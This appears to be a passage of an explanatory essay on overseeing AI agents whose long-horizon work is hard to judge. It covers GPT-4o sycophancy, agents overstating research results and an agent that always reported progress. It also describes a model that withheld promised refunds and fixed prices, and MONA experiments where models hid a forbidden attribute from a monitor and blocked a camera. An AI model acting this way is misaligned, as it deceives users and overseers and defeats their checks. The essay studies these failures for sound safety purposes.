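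In an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

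Nearly all the early signs were good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluations and the A/B test over their impressions.

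By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days' exposure was considerable.

This episode supports the premise less than it might seem to. Training the update was hard, and people needed only a few days to recognise that it was bad, but they judged it by its behaviour rather than its long-run outcome. Anyone can see flattery in a transcript without waiting to find out whether the flattered person makes worse decisions. The testers had begun to notice it before the release, when there were no long-run results, while the measured reactions of real users were misleadingly positive. The episode is therefore better evidence for examining what an agent does, as in process-based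 feedback, than for rewarding it according to early results.

The fault was also unusually easy to see because it was strong and appeared suddenly, so users could compare the new version with the one they had used days before. Slower and milder effects are harder to notice. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary from the time, points out that Rolling Stone had described people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and that this began before the April update. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) recounts a later report of a user who stopped sleeping and eating properly during days of continuous conversation, while the chatbot kept encouraging a sense of urgency and progress.

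In July 2025, a press article about such users prompted Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* (2025), which reviews the harms and OpenAI's response. Individual stories can't show how many people a chatbot has harmed, because some of the people in them might have become unwell without it. OpenAI could undo the April update within a day of deciding to, but restoring the previous version didn't show how many people the earlier versions had already harmed.

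## How well is the extended work of AI agents judged today?

People noticed GPT-4o's flattery by reading a few of its messages. AI agents now work on projects that would take a person days, and reading a few messages is rarely enough to judge that work. An overseer may have to go by a test result, the finished product or the agent's own report, and researchers have begun to check how reliable each of these is.

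### A week of human work

The usual measure of how much an agent can do unaided is its time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent completes half of the time, where length means the time a human expert would need. METR gives the agent many tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that can be written as

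$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that would take a person time $t$, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

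An overseer can't necessarily rely on an agent with a one-week horizon for a week's work. If $h$ is 40 hours and, for illustration, $\beta$ is 1, the agent completes 80% of 10-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

The horizon also doesn't measure how long the agent spends working, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It doesn't measure how long the consequences take to appear either. An agent might design a company's payment system in an afternoon, when a programmer would have needed a week. The company might learn only two years later that the design makes every change expensive.

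Estimates for the longest tasks are rough. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

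METR could not give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Even on tasks with automatic scoring, someone had to look at how the agent got its answer.

Agents do less well on the work that companies give them. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that success also depended on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models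 for users.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon for real research tasks at an 80% success rate at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. The most likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work depends on earlier conversations, other people and unwritten goals. METR warns about this difference. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

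### Developers who thought they were faster

People who work with AI may not know whether it is helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

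The developers had done the work themselves, and most tasks took only a few hours. But they couldn't know how the same task would have gone otherwise, because having done it once would affect a second attempt. They were judging from how the work had felt, like the shoppers who rated a misleading chatbot before they learned what they had bought.

The slowdown found in METR's first trial is out of date. Later in 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. Tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less among new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

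METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers admitted to holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, presumably the ones where it would have saved the most time. As the tools improve, fewer people will agree to work without them, so it gets harder to form a comparison group just as the question becomes more important.

Researchers at METR have also tried to estimate the productivity gain from a coding agent, using 5,305 transcripts of their colleagues' sessions, and they describe the result as an upper bound. A transcript records what the agent did, but someone has to guess how long a person would have taken alone, and whether that person would have done the task at all.

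The same difficulty arises in judging a whole company. In autumn 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders can't fully check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

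### Code that passes its tests

Developers usually check code with automated tests, which produce results quickly and so make a convenient reward for training agents. But passing the tests is a surrogate for what matters to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and want code they can still understand and extend in a few years.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, for reasons including poor code quality and violations of the project's conventions, as *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) also notes. In an earlier, smaller METR study, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 tasks, but none of its code was ready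 to use without changes.

Maintainers are imperfect judges too. When METR showed them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they approved only 68%. The estimate that they would reject about half of the AI's work already allows for this inconsistency. A fairer test might let the agents respond to criticism, as a human contributor would, and newer agents may do better. But the study shows how much a project could lose by accepting every change that passes the tests.

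Even a careful maintainer judges code too early to see some faults, which appear only when somebody builds on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski et al., 2026) tests for such faults by having agents extend their own earlier programs as new requirements arrive, over 93 stages in 20 problems. None of the 11 models tested completed any problem from beginning to end. The share of redundant code grew in about 90% of attempts, and in 80% of attempts the program's complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions. Human-written projects tracked over time stayed about level on both measures. Telling the agents to write cleaner code improved their initial code but didn't stop it from getting worse as they extended it.

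*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in real projects. It compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that had not. The adopters wrote much more code at first, but this gain disappeared after about two months. Their code also became about 41% more complex, and stayed that way. Because the developers chose whether to adopt the tool, other differences between the projects may explain part of the result. A manager who had measured only output after one month would have seen the gain but not the added complexity.

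### Research that looks finished

A research result is harder to test than a program, and agents' own accounts of their research have not been reliable. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but both overstated their results in their write-ups. Epoch could correct the write-ups because it could measure how well each method worked.

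In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published on. The agents did all the engineering, and the researchers who had done the original studies judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate. These judges had also spent months on the same questions, whereas an overseer who commissions research on a new question will usually know much less about it.

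METR's November update included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. But Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. In the other test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for recursive reward modelling, which depends on the judgement of AI assistants.

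Even when a computer can score an agent's final product, a good score can leave out a lot about how the agent works. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a program or improving a small AI model, with 2 to 12 hours for each. A program scored each result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same, at 0.663 and 0.652, but GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, and Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. The scores also did not measure originality. Only three of the 252 best solutions, one for each model on each task, used a new approach.

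Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on agents and concluded that a single pass-or-fail result gives less information as tasks get longer. For example, if a project fails when any of its 300 steps goes wrong, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 4.9% of such projects, and one that does so 98% of the time completes 0.2%. The first agent makes half as many mistakes, but it will still fail ten projects in a row about 60% of the time, so ten failures do little to distinguish the two. The failures also don't show which steps went wrong. Researchers increasingly score the individual steps instead, which requires them to know what a good step looks like.

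### An agent that always reported progress

An agent that works for weeks may have to decide many times whether its latest change was an improvement. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, studied what happens when it decides wrongly. Their agent repeatedly changed a product whose success depended on the reactions of simulated users. The agent had no access to those users. The researchers kept the agent and its tools the same and varied only who decided whether to keep each change:

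| Who decides | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The agent | Its own work |
| A separate AI judge | The whole product, the latest change and the judge's earlier verdicts |
| An outside program | How the simulated users react |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of the experiment, but users' reactions stayed the same or got worse in 56% of those rounds. When the agent made the decisions, it accepted every change, and the product ended up 19% below its best earlier version.

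The separate judge did not solve the problem. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the product worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The same judge accepted no false improvements on another task, where the product itself showed whether it met the specification. Park and Choi conclude that the judge was capable enough but lacked the necessary information, since even careful reading could not reveal how users would react.

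Results were better when the outside program decided which changes to accept than when the agent decided for itself. The average result was 110 when the agent received only the program's decisions, nearly as high as the 113 when it also received the numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from blocking bad changes rather than from teaching the agent what users liked.

This was a pilot study with one agent and simulated users, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. The idea came from a real project that ran for six weeks and 61 rounds, in which the agent kept producing and approving its own analyses while the real results stagnated. That project had no comparison group, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to the simulation.

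Park and Choi's remedy is to measure outcomes directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them. This works when the results arrive before the next round, as they did with their simulated users. If an agent managed the apple grower's orchard, measuring the harvest would not show whether the feeding plan had worked for five years. Until then, the grower would have to rely on the agent's account, much as the AI judge had to assess a product by reading about it before its users had reacted.

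### Shops and proofs

The outcome of some extended work is easy to judge. In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to less than $800, partly because Claude sold metal cubes below cost, so it was clear that Claude had run the shop badly.

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine business for a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. But Andon Labs read the transcripts and found that the model had promised customers refunds and not paid them. In a version with competing businesses, it had also coordinated prices with its rivals. Both practices increased its final balance. In a real business, customer anger and lawsuits might come after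 the year ended, so even the money earned can be a surrogate for the long-term outcome.

Computer-checked proofs have no such delayed problems. A Lean proof, such as the one OpenAI published in October 2026 to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is either valid or not, and later events can't change that. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can do so on the day they receive it. A proof that would have taken a person years to find can therefore be easier to judge than an afternoon's work on a payment system.

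### Judging automated alignment research

Leike's 2022 defence of the premise relied on AI systems doing alignment research that people could check without waiting for long-term results. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, doubt that people can check it well enough. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. This is because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

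Human researchers make undetected mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make the problem worse, partly because training pushes agents to satisfy their reviewers. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90, and 100 subtle ones, of which they catch 10. If training removes the kinds of error they caught, the next batch of work contains 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. Reviewers with the same skill then catch nine of each. The number of errors they find has fallen by 82%, from 100 to 18, but the actual number has fallen only by half, from 200 to 100.

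Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones, or rely on arguments that people can't evaluate. And because copies of a model share their training, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose three safety checks each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but 10% of the time if they always missed the same models. An assessor who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk a hundredfold, even if every result was reported accurately.

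Leike (2026), by then at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argued that researchers can now measure progress in many areas of alignment. For example, they test how well a model behaves by having one AI system try to provoke it into misbehaving and another judge the result. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available. Anthropic's models improved substantially on it during 2025.

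For research on how weaker overseers can train stronger models, Leike points to a measure called performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{weak overseer's score}}{\text{strong model's best score} - \text{weak overseer's score}}.$$

If the overseer answers 60% of questions correctly and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect training, the gap between them is 20 percentage points. If the strong model reaches 75% with the overseer's help, it has recovered 15 of those points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 75%. An agent can try many training methods and immediately see which scores highest. But researchers can calculate the PGR only if they know the right answers, and they want to use the method on questions whose answers nobody knows. As with any surrogate, they have to test whether success on the first kind of question predicts success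 on the second.

Leike admits that Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its research on overseeing advanced AI focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which it has reliable answers don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods have nothing to improve. Leike doesn't think this has to stop automated research, because models could try many ideas, keep the most interesting results and replicate them many times, and because decisions that require research taste take up only a small part of the team's time.

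A commenter on Leike's essay objected that replication catches random errors, but a model that repeats its own experiment may repeat its own mistake. The commenter added that fuzzy decisions come up in ordinary work too, not only in a few tasks that people could check separately. An agent writing ordinary code decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and any of those choices can mislead. If so, the small share of time that researchers spend on matters of taste is a poor measure of how much depends on them.

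Leike's stronger argument is that the first automated researchers need only be about as good as human ones, so human experts will still be able to read and understand their work. That seems right for work whose faults an expert can find by reading it, though it helped Kirgis and colleagues' experts that they already knew the questions. Leike expects judging to get harder once people can no longer follow what the models do, and compares that stage to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

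## How could agents that act for months or years be overseen?

Overseers who can no longer follow an agent's work may be tempted to reward it only for its results. Responding to Leike's 2022 essay, Paul Christiano described the trade-off. If overseers judge proposed actions, they lose some of what the agent knows, because a capable agent will learn things about the consequences of its actions that they don't. If they judge results, they benefit from that knowledge but also reward the agent for taking control of the measurement. The surest way to a high reward may be to seize the sensors, the channel that delivers the reward or the computers the agent runs on.

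Christiano was more worried about rewarding results, but he did not consider either problem serious at the time. He expected developers to combine the two kinds of feedback and adjust the mix as they learned. Delay makes both options worse, because an agent that waits a year for its reward has a year to interfere with the measurement, and an overseer who judges a plan in advance has to forecast effects that are years away.

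Ought (2022), a research organisation, compares two ways to train an AI that advises on business decisions. With outcome-based feedback, developers reward the AI for trades, product launches and hiring decisions that raised long-run returns. With process-based feedback, they train it to recommend what looks good beforehand to a person who has AI tools for examining each option. As a compromise, people could shortlist options that look about equally good, then let a program that predicts long-run returns choose among them. A bad prediction would then do less damage, because people would already have judged every option sensible.

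Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* recommends process-based feedback partly because it works for tasks where no outcome is available, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions. This is an advantage for long-horizon actions, but a plan can look good to careful people and still be harmful, as when physicians prescribed encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors.

### Approval in place of results

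Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) is a training method that uses process-based feedback to stop an agent from learning harmful plans its overseer can't detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed it at Google DeepMind (*MONA*, 2025). MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an early action credit for every reward that follows it. It trains the agent to maximise

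$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$ and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains each step only on

$$r^I_i + r^A_i,$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help in future. The training is myopic because it ignores later rewards. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead, but the overseer must do so without checking what the action really leads to.

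Suppose the apple grower scores the gardener's decisions in spring and pays a bonus for leaves in summer. Stripping the blossom raises the bonus from 10 to 14. The grower vaguely dislikes the idea and scores it −2, compared with 0 for leaving the blossom alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the two rewards, so stripping earns 12, leaving the blossom earns 10, and the gardener learns to strip. MONA trains the spring decision on the spring score alone, so the gardener learns to leave the blossom even if the grower doesn't know that stripping would inflate the bonus.

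Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An AI judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and its code did badly on better tests it had not seen. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on the unseen ones.

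In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always gave the right answer, while cash flow gave it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model scored almost perfectly and hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about 70%, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference.

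The third was a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox. The agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, but with MONA it pushed in one. When the researchers made the training take more future steps into account, the agent blocked the camera more often.

These experiments are good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to combine steps in harmful ways. But the language models' tasks had only two steps, and the researchers could check the true result immediately. The experiments did not test whether an overseer can sensibly approve actions whose effects take years to appear. If the grower wrongly approves of a heavy dose of nitrogen, MONA will train the gardener to apply it.

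### Where the approval comes from

MONA relies on the overseer's foresight instead of waiting for results, so much depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues describe six methods for doing this, which the table lists from roughly the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rejects plans they could not carry out |
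| Predicts how useful it will be if the agent continues | Rejects good plans they can't understand |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real | The agent may nudge them into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
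| Lets the agent finish the task for real | The same as ordinary training |

They expect the second method to be the right one in many cases. They also showed how a less safe method can fail. In the loan setting, they based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would make from the rewritten application. The model being trained soon learned to hide the nationality again, because this helped the copy decide correctly.

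An overseer who bases approval on a surrogate index or an AI forecast takes a similar risk. A good forecaster may correctly predict high measured profits in five years because it expects the agent to falsify the accounts. On the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), host Daniel Filan pointed out that overseers are safe if they don't foresee the reward at all, or if they foresee it and understand why it is bad. The danger arises when they can predict a good result but not how it will come about. David Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, thought this combination unlikely when a person imagines the future, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it.

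Filan's concern seems more serious for long-horizon actions, because predicting that a new company will make money is often easier than predicting how its managers will behave. An overseer could ask forecasters to explain how a plan would produce its result, as well as predict how large the result would be, and refuse to approve the plan if nobody can explain how it would get there.

### What MONA gives up

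An agent trained with MONA won't learn plans its overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. They think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move because people would not have approved of it in advance.

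Filan thought the example overstated the drawback, because commentators began to see the point of the move soon after AlphaGo played it. Some of AI's new opening moves are harder to understand, but looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see why they work. An overseer could therefore approve many surprising moves after some thought. But nobody can look ahead through a strange business plan in this way, so overseers of long projects may have to reject more good ideas.

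In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested what happens when a program has to learn which actions to approve, by training simple classifiers to give the approval in the grid game. In the original results, an agent with ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of games, while one trained with perfect approval never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The best agent with learned approval also never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games.

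That agent may have been safe only because it was incompetent. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to block the camera. The pilot doesn't show whether learned approval works, but it illustrates that an absence of bad behaviour means little if the agent isn't doing its job.

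MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes a single step. In the programming setting, a model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue in *MONA*, a blog post about the same research, that such hacks are easier to detect and less dangerous, because overseers can choose steps small enough to judge. A reply below the post recommends letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step, such as the page that opens when an agent clicks a link. That would catch many simple mistakes. But some small steps have effects that take years to appear. Releasing a gene into an ecosystem may take one step, and the overseer would learn almost nothing from its immediate result.

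### Judging the work or judging its source

In an essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a reader can judge a physics textbook's accuracy by checking its equations (output) or by finding out whether its authors are competent and careful (process). Carlsmith's "process" is broader than the steps that process-based feedback rewards. It also includes the AI system itself, how its developers trained it, and how it behaves elsewhere.

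The less an overseer can learn from the output, the more they have to rely on its source. A ten-year plan is an extreme case, because the output that matters won't exist until the decade is over. People usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but this evidence is harder to get for an AI system. Carlsmith suggests studying how systems behave when they move from tasks people can check to tasks they can't, and examining their internal workings. A system that was hiding its aims could distort both kinds of evidence, so researchers would also have to test for such concealment.

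Carlsmith doubts that developers can solve the problem simply by training on long-run results. Such training is slow, and examples are scarce. If each result takes a year, 1,000 successive adjustments will take 1,000 years. Running 10,000 projects at once would provide plenty of examples but still allow only one round of adjustments a year.

One reply to Carlsmith is that people eventually notice failure even if they aren't good at evaluating work. A company that hires a bad head of marketing will see that it has few new customers, and one that hires a bad technology chief will see that its website doesn't work. On this view, bridges are unusual because their failure is both delayed and catastrophic. Agents also don't need to practise the whole task, since people reached the moon without training on earlier moon landings.

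The commenter then imagines giving an AI system $100,000 and promising to press a reward button if it turns the money into $1 billion. The owner waits another year before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for fraud. If the system wants the reward and can plan far ahead, it has a reason to make the money legally, or at least to avoid getting caught. The commenter expects such arrangements to make enormous profits until an AI system becomes able to take control, and so is not arguing that they are safe.

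Agents can carry out long plans without training on many completed ones. Waiting for problems to appear works well for failures that are large, visible and easy to attribute. But a lack of new customers could be due to a recession, and people didn't notice the harm from the painkiller rofecoxib just by waiting. If nobody compares the agent's results with what would have happened otherwise, a moderate failure can continue for years while everyone thinks it is a success.

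### Do lessons from short tasks carry over?

Most training uses tasks whose results arrive quickly, so it matters whether agents will behave equally well on longer ones. In a GPT-3-era discussion with Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that long tasks often differ in kind from short ones. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has little to do with reducing it over ten years. Ngo therefore expected that training on many short tasks would teach agents a general habit of following instructions, which they would then apply to long ones.

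Christiano thought agents might instead learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. Both motives produce similar behaviour when that person can judge the result, so we can't tell from good training scores which one an agent has learned. They might lead to different behaviour on a long project, where the agent has more chances to make a bad result look good.

Ngo was optimistic mainly because people can judge an agent in use much more thoroughly than each example in its training. Whole academic fields might spend years studying what the most powerful systems do. The agent would have had no practice at fooling such studies, so doing well in them would be better evidence that it was really following instructions.

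Christiano replied that developers would try several training methods and keep the ones that did well in these more thorough evaluations. This selects for agents that do well in the evaluations, whether for good or bad reasons. Suppose developers train on people's ratings after a week and choose between agents by ratings after a year, but care about ratings after 100 years. Christiano thought there was a significant chance of getting agents that work well for a year but not indefinitely.

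They also disagreed about how much long-run data developers could use. Christiano gave roughly even odds that training on consequences over useful horizons would be too expensive, and thought collecting 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans was realistic. Ngo expected much less of such training. Historical examples would save time, but people chose those plans for reasons that may also have affected the results. Having many examples wouldn't fix this problem, as Pandora's records showed.

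Agents have since learned to finish software tasks that would take a person a week, which supports the view that skill carries over to longer work. This doesn't settle the disagreement about motives, because a computer can check the results of most of those tasks on the same day. Overseers could test motives directly by training agents on ratings given after one week and comparing those ratings with results after a month and a year. They should use agents whose mistakes would do little harm.

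### Acting before the results arrive

Overseers cannot know today whether a five-year plan will succeed, however they reward the agent, so they also need rules for acting before they know the outcome. One rule is to widen an agent's authority in stages. An agent might start by recommending purchases, then make small ones, and later negotiate contracts. This limits the damage a bad agent can do while its track record is short.

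But success at one stage can be weak evidence about the next. If an agent makes 300 purchases without a serious mistake, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. An overseer who then permits 5,000 purchases could get 50 serious mistakes. The record also omits mistakes that haven't yet been discovered. And waiting a year at each of five stages would take longer than most models stay in use.

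Provisional approval makes sense when a long wait would be worse than a mistake, as it sometimes is. The overseer lets a plan go ahead on condition that somebody confirms its benefit by a fixed date. This can go wrong, as it did with accelerated approval for drugs, where confirmation often came late or used another surrogate measure. The overseer should therefore start the confirming study before the plan, choose the final outcome in advance, and make the permission expire automatically if the results don't arrive on time. Even so, people may depend on the plan by then, and withdrawing it may itself do harm.

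A confirming study usually needs a randomised holdout, so the overseer can separate the plan's effect from the effect of a recession or a mild winter. The holdout has to last as long as the effects take to appear, and Facebook's quality terms took up to two years to show their benefit. A holdout can't measure a change that affects everyone, such as a new national law, and it may miss harms that nobody thought to record.

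The overseer could also delay the agent's reward. Companies sometimes hold back part of an executive's bonus for several years, which gives the executive less reason to raise this year's profits at the expense of later ones. For an AI agent, the developer would delay the training signal. This makes it harder for the agent to earn reward by doing well on a misleading surrogate. But the eventual result still depends partly on luck, and by the time it arrives, the developer may be training a successor that would have acted differently.

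Delayed reward also conflicts with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues accept that giving feedback after the outcome, as Liang and colleagues did in their shopping experiments, may reduce flattery, which takes a single step. But they warn that rewarding later results encourages hacks that take several steps. The LessWrong post *reward button alignment* considers an AI system that works only to make a person press a reward button, and calls this "a terrible plan". The discussion below the post explains that the system might learn to value seeming to complete its task, and to avoid getting caught rather than avoid misbehaving.

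Overseers can mix the two kinds of reward according to how easily an agent could interfere with the result. A reward based on next year's rainfall forecasts would be fairly safe because the agent can't change the weather, but one based on customer complaints would be riskier if the agent also ran the complaints department.

Limits on irreversible actions are useful whatever the reward. The overseer might let an agent sign three-month contracts but require a person's approval for five-year ones. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes technical limits such as restricted permissions, ways for people to approve actions or take over, and mechanisms for undoing actions. The undo mechanisms work best on computers. A program can restore a deleted file, but not a supplier that went bankrupt after losing an order. Many small reversible actions can also add up to something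 irreversible, so overseers should limit the total as well as each action.

Finally, overseers can keep records for later review. The record of each important decision should include what the agent knew, which alternatives it considered and what it expected to happen. Reviewers can then judge the decision by the information available at the time, which may reduce outcome bias. Qi and colleagues recommend both logs that reveal tampering and rules for deleting sensitive data. An overseer who wants to investigate a harm after ten years will have to reconcile the two. The lack of such records still hampers researchers studying DES. However, records don't prevent the first harm, and an agent's account of its reasons may be false.

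### An agent that buys for 200 sites

Suppose a company with 200 sites lets an agent set purchasing policy at 160 of them for a year, while the other 40, chosen at random, keep the old policy. The company then compares the two groups' yearly running costs per site, on a scale where the average is 100. Other differences between sites make these costs vary with a standard deviation of 10.

The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

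$$10\sqrt{\frac{1}{160}+\frac{1}{40}} \approx 1.77.$$

For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the true difference has to be 2.8 times the standard error, or about 5%. If the agent's true saving is 3% a year, which could be a lot of money, the company has only about a 40% chance of getting a significant result. If the company observes a saving of 2%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a saving of 5.5% to an extra cost of 1.5%.

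The company could reduce the detectable difference to about 4 by holding out 100 sites. Adjusting for last year's costs would help more. If the correlation between last year's and this year's costs is 0.8, the adjustment reduces the unexplained standard deviation from 10 to 6, and the detectable difference with 40 held-out sites falls to about 3. Without the adjustment, detecting a difference of 2 would take 1,225 sites, with a fifth of them held out.

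Holding out sites is not very expensive. If the agent saves 5 at each site, leaving out 40 sites costs 200, or 1% of the company's spending. The holdout also keeps the old suppliers in business, so the company can return to them if the new policy fails.

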